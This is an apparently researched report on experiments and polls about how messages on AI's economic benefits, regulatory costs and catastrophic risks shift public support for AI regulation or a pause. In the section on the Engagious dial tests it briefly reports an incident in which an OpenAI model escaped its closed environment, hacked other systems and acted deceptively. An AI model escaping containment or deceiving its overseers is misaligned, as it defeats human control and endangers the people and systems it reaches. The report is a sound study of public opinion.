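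Most of those policies concern workplace technology in general. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, studied AI specifically, surveying large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. They asked about regulation in areas such as privacy, misinformation, security, discrimination and the replacement of workers. Some respondents read about the risks of AI, some about the costs of regulating it, and some about alternatives to government regulation. All three arguments could change support in most countries. In most policy areas, the argument about costs reduced support the most.

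An industry that wants less regulation would therefore do better to tell people what a rule will cost them than to promise growth from AI. The optimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had a small and uncertain effect on demand for intervention, and it did not reduce support for constraints on big tech. Listeners who hear only that AI will bring growth have to infer that regulation would hinder it, and many may not believe that. Kuo and Gallego's cost argument stated that link explicitly. However, the two teams used different questions in different countries, and no experiment has compared the two messages directly.

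Neither cost experiment showed any participants the argument that a rule would not harm growth. Supporters of regulation often make this argument, and it would be the most natural reply to warnings about costs.

### Why good news does little to weaken support for rules

Two American experiments compared favourable and unfavourable messages about AI more broadly. In one, from May 2024, about 3,000 people read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on the benefits of AI, a parallel article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the economic argument was one of several.

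The article on benefits made readers more hopeful about AI's effects, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the article on risks made them less hopeful, by 0.80 points. The article on risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, again on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits did not detectably lower that importance, although the researchers had predicted that it would. One weakness is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which they could not do in the group that had no article. That group ended with 1,330 people and the others with 829 and 877, so the readers who remained may have been unusually patient or interested.

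Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested claims about AI's environmental effects rather than its economic ones. Some of their 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy and speeds the shift away from fossil fuels, others read that its own energy use rivals that of whole countries, and the rest read nothing. All participants then rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, each on a scale from −100 to 100.

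Praise raised the environmental rating by 20.5 points, and criticism lowered it by 29.4. Criticism raised support for regulation by 5.4 points. Praise lowered that support by 4.2 points, which the abstract presents as a finding, but the estimate is not significant at the 5 percent level even in a one-sided test (p = 0.069). Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

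The table shows the three comparisons. The figures in brackets give each change as a share of the scale's full range, which makes the scales roughly comparable.

| What people read | What they judged | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech on growth and jobs (Battiston and colleagues) | Whether politicians should intervene, yes or no | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |
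| Mock news article on benefits or risks | Importance of federal regulation, 1 to 7 | No clear change | +0.21 (3.5%) |
| Text on AI and the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | Stricter environmental rules for AI firms, −100 to 100 | −4.2, uncertain (2.1%) | +5.4 (2.7%) |

All of these effects are small. In each row, the bad news had a larger or at least more certain effect than the good news. People's opinions of AI also changed several times more than their opinions of regulation did. In the environmental experiment, opinions of AI improved by 20 points while support for rules fell by about 4 points.

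One reason may be that people can think highly of a technology and still want the government to supervise it, as most do with medicines and aircraft. In support of this, the survey study *What governs attitudes towards AI* found that the benefits people saw in AI helped explain their attitudes to using it but not to governing it. Support for regulation also starts high, so the people who still favour it after years of industry promises may be those whom such promises do not persuade.

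Optimistic messages about AI have clearer effects on support for policies that promote it than on support for regulation. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a text praising AI raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, nearly four times its effect on regulation. The text described the same kind of energy saving, which makes the gap look larger. But Battiston and colleagues' optimistic speech also raised support for innovation tax credits. Promises of economic benefit may do more to increase support for public funding of AI than to reduce support for regulating AI companies.

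Across all four experiments, the message about a loss was stronger than the message about a gain, whichever side it favoured. The pro-industry argument was the stronger one only in Kuo and Gallego's results, where it warned that regulation would take away growth and low prices, while the weaker argument described something that regulation would give. Other differences between the texts could produce the same pattern, such as how new each argument was to readers. If the pattern holds, advocates of regulation will find warnings about losses from regulation harder to answer than promises about AI.

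None of these economic experiments asked about a pause. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), however, people who read about deceptive uses of AI by political campaigns were significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. In one study, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats who had read nothing about deception already favoured a ban. A present-day grievance can apparently increase support for halting AI without any mention of extinction or loss of control, the dangers that Hoes and Gilardi and others have tested. It is not known whether a grievance about jobs would do the same. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did ask about banning AI, but it compared very general messages, one about social progress and one about opening Pandora's box.

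### Promises of growth have had tests, and replies to them have not

In experiments, researchers have told people that AI will bring growth, that it will destroy jobs, and that regulating it will be expensive. They do not appear to have tested how support for regulation or a pause changes when people are told that a promised economic benefit is exaggerated, or that AI is less capable than its makers say. Campaigns test messages privately but have little reason to isolate the effect of these claims.

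Promising growth lowers demand for intervention by 2.6 points, but the effect of disputing growth cannot be reliably inferred by reversing the sign. In Battiston and colleagues' results on big tech, the optimistic speech raised support for constraints by 2.4 points. Reversing the sign would predict that the pessimistic speech lowered support by 2.4 points, but it raised support by 2.5.

A little algebra makes the mistake plain. Suppose that reading any speech about AI shifts support by an amount *a*, simply because it draws attention to the subject, and that the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts then shift it by equal and opposite amounts, −*c* and +*c*. For demand for intervention,

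*a* − *c* = −2.6 and *a* + *c* = 6.7

which gives *a* = 2.05 and *c* = 4.65. For constraints on big tech, the same sums give *a* = 2.45 and *c* = 0.05. On these assumptions the speeches pushed people towards government action by 2 points or so whatever they predicted. Reversing the sign of the optimistic result reverses *a* along with *c*, although a reply would draw attention to AI just as a promise does.

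The assumption that the forecasts are equal and opposite is doubtful, and it is probably false for a rebuttal of the promise. The opposite of "AI will raise productivity and create jobs" is that AI will leave both about where they are. That is much less dramatic than the claim in the pessimistic speech, and it may imply that AI is too weak to need regulating. Similarly, in the repeat of the affect-heuristic experiment, promises of large benefits made technologies seem safer, but news of small benefits did not make them seem riskier.

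A reply to the promise can also change the minds only of people who believe it. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and only 24 percent expected AI to increase it, so most would not change their views if told that AI will not create jobs. However, more people may believe in growth than in new jobs, since profits and output can rise while employment falls. A reply about growth could therefore change more minds.

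In the closest thing to a rebuttal experiment, *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) tried to correct fears about automation rather than hopes. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the US and German workforces. One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because firms that use it become more competitive and may hire more. As evidence, the researchers cited a study of 17 countries in which robots had left total hours worked unchanged.

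The correction reduced concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift compared with how widely answers typically spread around the average. The reduction seems to have lasted, since opinions had not bounced back in a later survey. The correction's effect on views about redistribution, help for the poor, unemployment support and retraining depended on how people already felt about technology. Optimists became less supportive of such measures, while people with neutral views became somewhat more supportive. Pessimists did not change their policy views, even though the correction had reduced their fears about unemployment the most.

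The same accurate information led different people to opposite conclusions, and the group that learned the most about unemployment drew no conclusion about policy. A reply to an economic promise could easily divide its audience in a similar way. The average effect might then be near zero even though hardly anyone's own response was. The experiment predates ChatGPT and did not ask about regulating AI, so it does not show which listeners would become more supportive of regulation and which less.

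Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing the claim that AI is less advanced than people think. They told 2,440 American adults that transformative AI would arrive at various dates, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the early dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income. Forecasting that transformative AI is decades away apparently did not make people much less willing to have the government prepare for it. But a distant date is a milder message than the claim that companies are overselling a poor product, which also accuses them of dishonesty. Retraining and basic income are also remedies for unemployment, and people might judge a safety rule differently.

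Two experiments registered with the American Economic Association will add to this evidence. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give 3,500 to 4,000 people, mostly in low- and middle-income countries, information on topics that include AI's threat to jobs and the opportunities it creates, and then ask them about regulation. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people a video about how technology can replace workers, about how it can make them more productive, or about something unrelated, and then measure outcomes that include an index of support for AI regulation. Neither experiment will close the gap, because participants hear good or bad economic news but never a promise followed by a reply to it.

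A proper test would need at least four groups who all read the same promise of growth, with one group reading nothing more. The others would also read that the gains will be small even though AI is very capable, that they will be small because AI works badly, or that they will be large but go to a few owners. Researchers would then ask participants how powerful they think AI is and, separately, whether they want safety testing, job protection or a pause.

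If 64 percent of people already favour a policy, such an experiment would need about 5,300 people per group, or more than 21,000 across four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 2.6 percentage points. Each group would be roughly twice the size of Battiston and colleagues' groups. With 1,000 people per group, a team would usually miss an effect of that size, so if it found no difference, it could conclude little about whether the reply had worked.

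## Experiments on long-run safety arguments

People who warn that AI may escape human control or kill everyone usually want to raise support for regulation. Critics have suggested three ways the warning could instead reduce support. It may draw concern away from harms that AI already causes, which is called the distraction hypothesis. It may sound so far-fetched that listeners stop trusting the speaker. Or it may serve as an advertisement for AI, because a technology that could end the world could presumably also make a lot of money.

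Three large experiments have tested distraction directly. The evidence on implausibility is weaker and comes mostly from focus groups. Nobody appears to have published a test of the advertising effect, although one team collected data that could be used to test it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. They dismissed stories about existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, as fearmongering. Other critics add that distracting people from present risks suits technology companies. If such stories do distract people, those who have just read about an AI catastrophe should care less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

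Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not change them to fit the results.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

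The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Month (2024) | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
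| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would still be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

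The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 6 or 7 percent of the five-point scale's range. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms on any measure, and in February they increased it. Only one result favours the distraction hypothesis. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold. But they also rated those harms as somewhat more likely, and neither difference reappeared in June's larger sample. The June results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale improbable for either likelihood or impact, so any distraction effect of these headlines is likely to be very small.

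In June, participants in general thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to rate existential harms much higher than serious immediate ones.

The experiments cover only part of the public argument about distraction. Survey participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. In February and May, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank AI's effects, which forces a choice, but their article gives no figures from those rankings. Distraction could also occur at the level of the organisations that lobby governments. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has said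 he was wrong about both levels. He says that since 2023 campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are unwilling to work together.

The article also leaves open whether distraction works in reverse, with talk of job losses making catastrophe seem less important. Campaigners who start with job losses and hope to move on to catastrophe need to know this.

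### Worries that reinforce each other

Scott Alexander had rejected the distraction argument, without survey data, in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He was answering readers who defended an article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. They suggested that the public has only so much attention to give AI, so concern about superintelligence takes attention away from unemployment and autonomous weapons.

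Alexander applied the same reasoning to other subjects. Hardly anyone says that people should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or about pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics. Concern about one kind of police abuse makes people more willing to believe in the other, so economists would call the two worries complements. Unrelated worries, such as obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants, barely affect each other. Two worries are substitutes if more of one reduces the other, and Alexander could think of almost no examples apart from the supposed conflict over AI.

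He allows some exceptions. A charity with money earmarked for disability has to choose between researching cures and supporting people who are disabled now. Political opponents also bring up one problem to derail discussion of another, as when someone tells an opponent of abortion to worry about newborn health instead, but he regards this as bad-faith point-scoring. He doubts that the exception for money applies to AI because, he argues, the people who fund work on long-term AI risk would otherwise fund efforts to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, not work on algorithmic bias.

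This is a good argument about public concern but a less convincing one about legislation. A parliament that expects to pass one AI bill in a session is much like the disability charity, because time spent on one clause cannot be spent on another. Alexander's method also relies on noticing which arguments sound strange, and he concedes that supporters of different causes may avoid attacking each other out of courtesy, which would hide some real trade-offs.

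Hoes and Gilardi's results fit his view loosely. Concern about immediate harms rose in February, as one would expect if worries about catastrophe and immediate harms are complements, but the June estimates are smaller and the effect could be zero. Reading about AI catastrophe may make people slightly more worried about AI in general, or it may have no effect on their other worries.

### Support for regulation, and warnings as advertising

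Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are often cited in debates about AI policy, but the published results cover participants' worries about AI, not their views on policy. The researchers asked whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one, and in May they asked about support for AI governance, but the article does not report the answers. It also gives no effect sizes for the headlines about AI's benefits, so it cannot show whether good news makes people less afraid of catastrophe. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate both the policy results and these effect sizes.

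In May they also asked participants how powerful they thought AI was and how they felt about it. Those answers, which have not been reported, are the obvious place to look for an advertising effect. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who opposes slowing AI down, lists companies "seeking to promote the power of their technology" among those who spread alarm about AI. He is describing a motive, and a company with that motive could still be wrong about how the public will react.

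Even if warnings make AI seem more powerful, support for regulation need not fall. In the earlier invented example, a person supports a rule if its net gain exceeds 2. If a warning doubles her estimate of AI's power, and harm and benefit both double with it, the net gain rises from 3 to 6 for the mild regulation, which she already supported, and from 1.8 to 3.6 for the pause, which she now supports too.

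The warning backfires only if it makes her more hopeful about AI's benefits as well as more impressed by its power. Suppose it also leads her to expect a benefit of 9 from each unit of power, instead of 8. Her net loss from the pause is then 2 × (9 − 8.1), or 1.8, so she opposes the pause again, although she still supports the mild regulation. An advertising effect would therefore reduce support for a pause before it reduced support for ordinary rules.

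In Efendic and colleagues' experiment, people who read about a technology's hazards came to think it less beneficial, which gives some reason to doubt that warnings raise hopes in this way. But the experiment did not include AI or any technology that offered a country military power over its rivals. Someone who learns that AI could be decisive in a war may want her own country to build it first.

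### Which warnings people say would move them

Warnings that don't distract anyone can still be a poor way to recruit supporters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and a third works at Blue State, a campaign agency.

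A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and scores zero if they pick it equally often as each. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average.

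Jobs came first. Children did nearly as well and had the most consistent scores across the three messages. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it says existential risk did worst "across all demographics".

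Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence could lower a theme's average considerably. A single message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real sharply lowered the mental health average. Better writing might similarly have raised the average for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

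People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. Participants in the team's focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This is consistent with Battiston and colleagues' experiment, where a speech about job losses raised demand for intervention but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition.

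Disbelief alone does not seem to explain why the extinction argument did so badly. In the same month, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

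They give a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They explain that it did so because audiences knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions had lived through the bombing of cities. If they are right, an extinction warning might work much better once people can connect it to something that has already happened.

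### The British study

Ng's letter describes a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI. He reports that the extinction message "largely failed", while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage did better. Messages about job loss and harm to children also motivated people, he says. He doesn't name the group, but his description fits a trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements.

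In the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab's director planned to divide people among eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The team would then measure people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. This design is stronger than a MaxDiff ranking because each person reads about one harm and doesn't have to guess which of several messages would be more persuasive.

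*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, gives a second-hand report of a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on harms to others they felt responsible for.

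The index is probably relative, because the leading theme scores exactly 100. A score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14 percent of people would act, and the gap between 100 and 14 could represent a large or small difference in behaviour. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3 percent in Battiston and colleagues' survey, but the essay does not break the signatures down by theme. If the team kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two groups' signing rates.

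The essay deserves some caution as a source because it misstates one of the three psychological barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, replacing the lack of personal connection with the idea that stories need a hero and a victim. Still, Ng, who opposes these campaigns, and the essay's author, who supports them, agree that arguments about extinction did badly and arguments about the environment did well.

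Jobs came first in the American ranking but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test did not include the environment, which might have ranked higher than jobs there too. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment had already shown that criticism of AI's energy use raises American support for regulating AI companies.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment that complicates the advice to stick to present harms. People found a hypothetical future story about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent more compelling than several stories taken from real news reports. Campaigners may therefore be able to make a future danger persuasive by describing what happens to one person, although a poisoning is much easier to picture than the loss of human control.

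### Why a warning can do no harm and still come last

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential threats reduced people's other worries, compared with reading nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with each other and had no control group. The warning about existential threats could therefore be harmless in the first study and rank last in the second without contradiction.

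In a hypothetical example, 40 percent of people would sign a petition for AI regulation after reading nothing, 42 percent after reading about extinction and 47 percent after reading about jobs. The extinction message ranks below the jobs message but still gains supporters. A MaxDiff test would give the same ranking if the figures were 35 percent for extinction and 40 percent for jobs, in which case the extinction message would lose supporters. The October 2025 test cannot show which of these is happening.

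The comparison does matter to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. With the first set of numbers, an advertisement about extinction would get five fewer signatures per hundred people reached than one about jobs. This is a kind of distraction, but the messages compete for the campaign's budget rather than the listener's attention, which makes it close to Alexander's exception for earmarked money. A campaign with time for both messages may not have to choose between them.

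What the recruits want also matters. Someone who signs a petition because chatbots have harmed children may be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about such cases will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single environmental agenda. But they accept that this may not happen, and that a campaign could end with parental controls and content warnings. Neither their message test nor the British index, as the essay describes it, shows which policies people wanted after reading each message.

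### Before and after a real incident

The best evidence on whether catastrophe sounds implausible comes from dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. The American research firm Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the reactions but gives no figures or sample sizes, so the findings are best treated as informed impressions.

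In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Participants nevertheless supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies were:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents by AI companies
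- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The catastrophe argument failed to persuade many conservatives, but it did not put them off the rules. This is evidence against the idea that an implausible warning discredits whatever the speaker proposes next. The evidence is not conclusive, because the script also covered jobs, privacy and harm to children, which may have offset any damage from the warning, and because Engagious had no group that heard the same script without the catastrophe argument.

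For August, Engagious replaced the company leaders with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed plausible. Some people mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, which seems to have helped the argument because the script had admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction.

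The incident was probably the main reason for the change, but Engagious made other edits to the script at the same time. It added the admission about science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising. The tests also cannot show whether the July script failed because people distrust company leaders or because predictions are less persuasive than events.

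Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation. Participants did not believe much of it, including its claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and would solve its own energy problem. Critics of AI's economic promise may therefore have less to rebut than they suppose, at least with audiences like these. However, the firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and AI companies might have written a stronger script against them.

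Some resistance to regulation remained after the August script. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

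The other studies predate the incidents of summer 2026. Hoes and Gilardi finished in June 2024, Trippenbach and colleagues in October 2025 and Social Change Lab in March 2026, so they measured reactions to a danger that most people knew only from predictions and films. No published experiment has repeated any of them since the incidents. Extinction messages may no longer rank so low, particularly those that begin with something an AI system has done.

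If more people believed AI could cause a catastrophe, support for rules might not rise much, since Engagious' participants already favoured the six policies in July. Support for a pause, which costs more and is harder to justify by present harms alone, could rise more, but participants did not hear about a pause.

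## Opinion surveys on safety, growth and the pace of AI

Most Americans already want AI regulated, whatever arguments they have heard. In an Associated Press-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In early October, 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, a poll of 2,980 people by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California (USC) found that 76 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

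AI is still a much lower public priority than the cost of living. In Navigator's poll, 21 percent put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7 percent in December 2025, while 61 percent chose inflation.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, as did most for economic growth and about half for promoting innovation. More people rated safety as important than growth or innovation, but they could call everything important, so the ratings don't show how much growth anyone would sacrifice for safety.

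### When people have to choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. A proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short account of AI's benefits and risks. The benefits listed for the workplace included productivity and economic growth.

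Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. In about three of every seven pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won roughly 60 percent of the time.

In the conjoint experiment, two choices in five went to innovation, far more than a direct question would suggest. In a Fox News poll of American voters, 80 percent said regulation should put protecting the public first and only 19 percent chose promoting innovation. Americans favor safety more than the seven-country average, which explains some of the difference. Respondents in the experiment also had two other features to weigh, and people asked directly may choose protecting the public because it sounds more respectable.

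The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China, it was too small to distinguish from chance after Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the sample to match the population. They suggest that people in countries with large AI sectors and more room for economic growth may care more about AI's economic benefits. Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs also had a weaker preference for safety. Politicians tend to come from that group, so they may be somewhat more receptive to arguments about innovation than their voters are. Left-right ideology made no difference to the preference for safety.

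"Innovation" is only a rough proxy for economic benefit, because it doesn't necessarily raise wages or lower prices. Respondents also weren't told how much a safety rule would reduce growth. They rated even the innovation proposals above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so many who chose innovation still wanted some regulation.

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports an older conjoint experiment that dealt with jobs directly. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India compared pairs of algorithms and chose which one to prohibit. Depending on the country, they were 7 to 14 points less likely to ban an algorithm that created jobs, and 7 to 15 points more likely to ban one that raised the risk of unemployment for people like them. Gains and losses therefore mattered about equally, whereas in the message experiments bad news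 usually had the larger effect.

The benefit may have mattered more here because Ehret stated it as a fact about a particular algorithm, whereas a politician's promise that AI will create jobs has to be believed first. Respondents also had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so a benefit could only shift the ban to the other algorithm. When an algorithm discriminated, passed on private data without consent and made decisions that nobody could understand, Ehret found no sign that people were less willing than average to ban it, even if it created jobs and threatened none. The samples were small and made up of online volunteers, and the data are now seven years old.

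### Optimists want regulation too, though fewer want more of it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over ten years. USC asked a similar question in October and found 76 percent, and the rise may reflect the summer's AI incidents. But the two teams used different panels, and the USC survey also covered data centres and distrust of technology companies, which might have made respondents more likely to favour regulation.

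The centre's own tables, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), break the answers down by the impact people expected.

| Expected impact of AI on the US | People | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
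| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

Demand for regulation rises by 40 points from the top row to the bottom, and more than half of that rise falls between those with mixed expectations and those who are somewhat negative. The two optimistic groups hardly differ, but the first has only 84 people, so its figure could easily be off by more than ten points. Almost half of the optimists still wanted the government to do more, and very few thought it had done too much. Oddly, the most pessimistic group was the most likely to say "too much", perhaps because some of them distrust the government as well as AI.

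People who use AI often are more optimistic about it than those who don't. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. Among daily users, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive impact on society, while 74 percent of non-users expected a negative one. Yet only 3 percent of daily users said no regulation was needed, compared with 6 percent of non-users. Whittaker concludes that familiarity with AI reduces fear but not demand for regulation.

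Support for AI regulation varies somewhat with how often people use AI and how they feel about it. Asking whether there should be no rules at all shows little of this variation, because almost everyone in every group rejects that option. Differences appear when pollsters ask whether people want more regulation. In Navigator's poll, 62 percent of frequent users and 57 percent of people who love the technology said yes, compared with 66 percent overall. In the USC survey, 73 percent of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 84 percent of those who used AI less than monthly and 76 percent of non-users.

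A German survey from June 2023 has the same limitation as Whittaker's question. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) fitted a statistical network to the answers of 1,506 people to see which opinions predict others. The belief that AI will make everyday life easier accounted for about half of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both, but almost none of the variation in whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. Since 90 percent wanted such requirements, there was little variation to explain. Optimism seems to affect how much regulation people want more than whether they want any.

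### Why the table doesn't predict what an argument would do

In Annenberg's table, support for regulation is nearly twice as high among pessimists as among optimists. Turning optimists into pessimists would close that gap only if people's expectations caused their views on policy. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already want companies brought under control may expect the worst from their products for that reason.

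Distrust of technology companies could also lead people both to expect harm from AI and to want it regulated. In the USC survey, 71 percent of people did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centres, and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin describe this distrust as a key predictor of wanting regulation. Telling someone who distrusts the companies that AI will add only 1 percent to GDP would not affect that distrust, so their views on regulation might not change.

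In the Annenberg survey, people who are pessimistic about AI are about 35 points more likely than optimists to say the government has done too little, and party loyalty explains little of that gap. Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans and more likely to say the government has done too little, by 77 percent to 53, but the mix of parties among pessimists and optimists would by itself produce a gap of only about 5 points.

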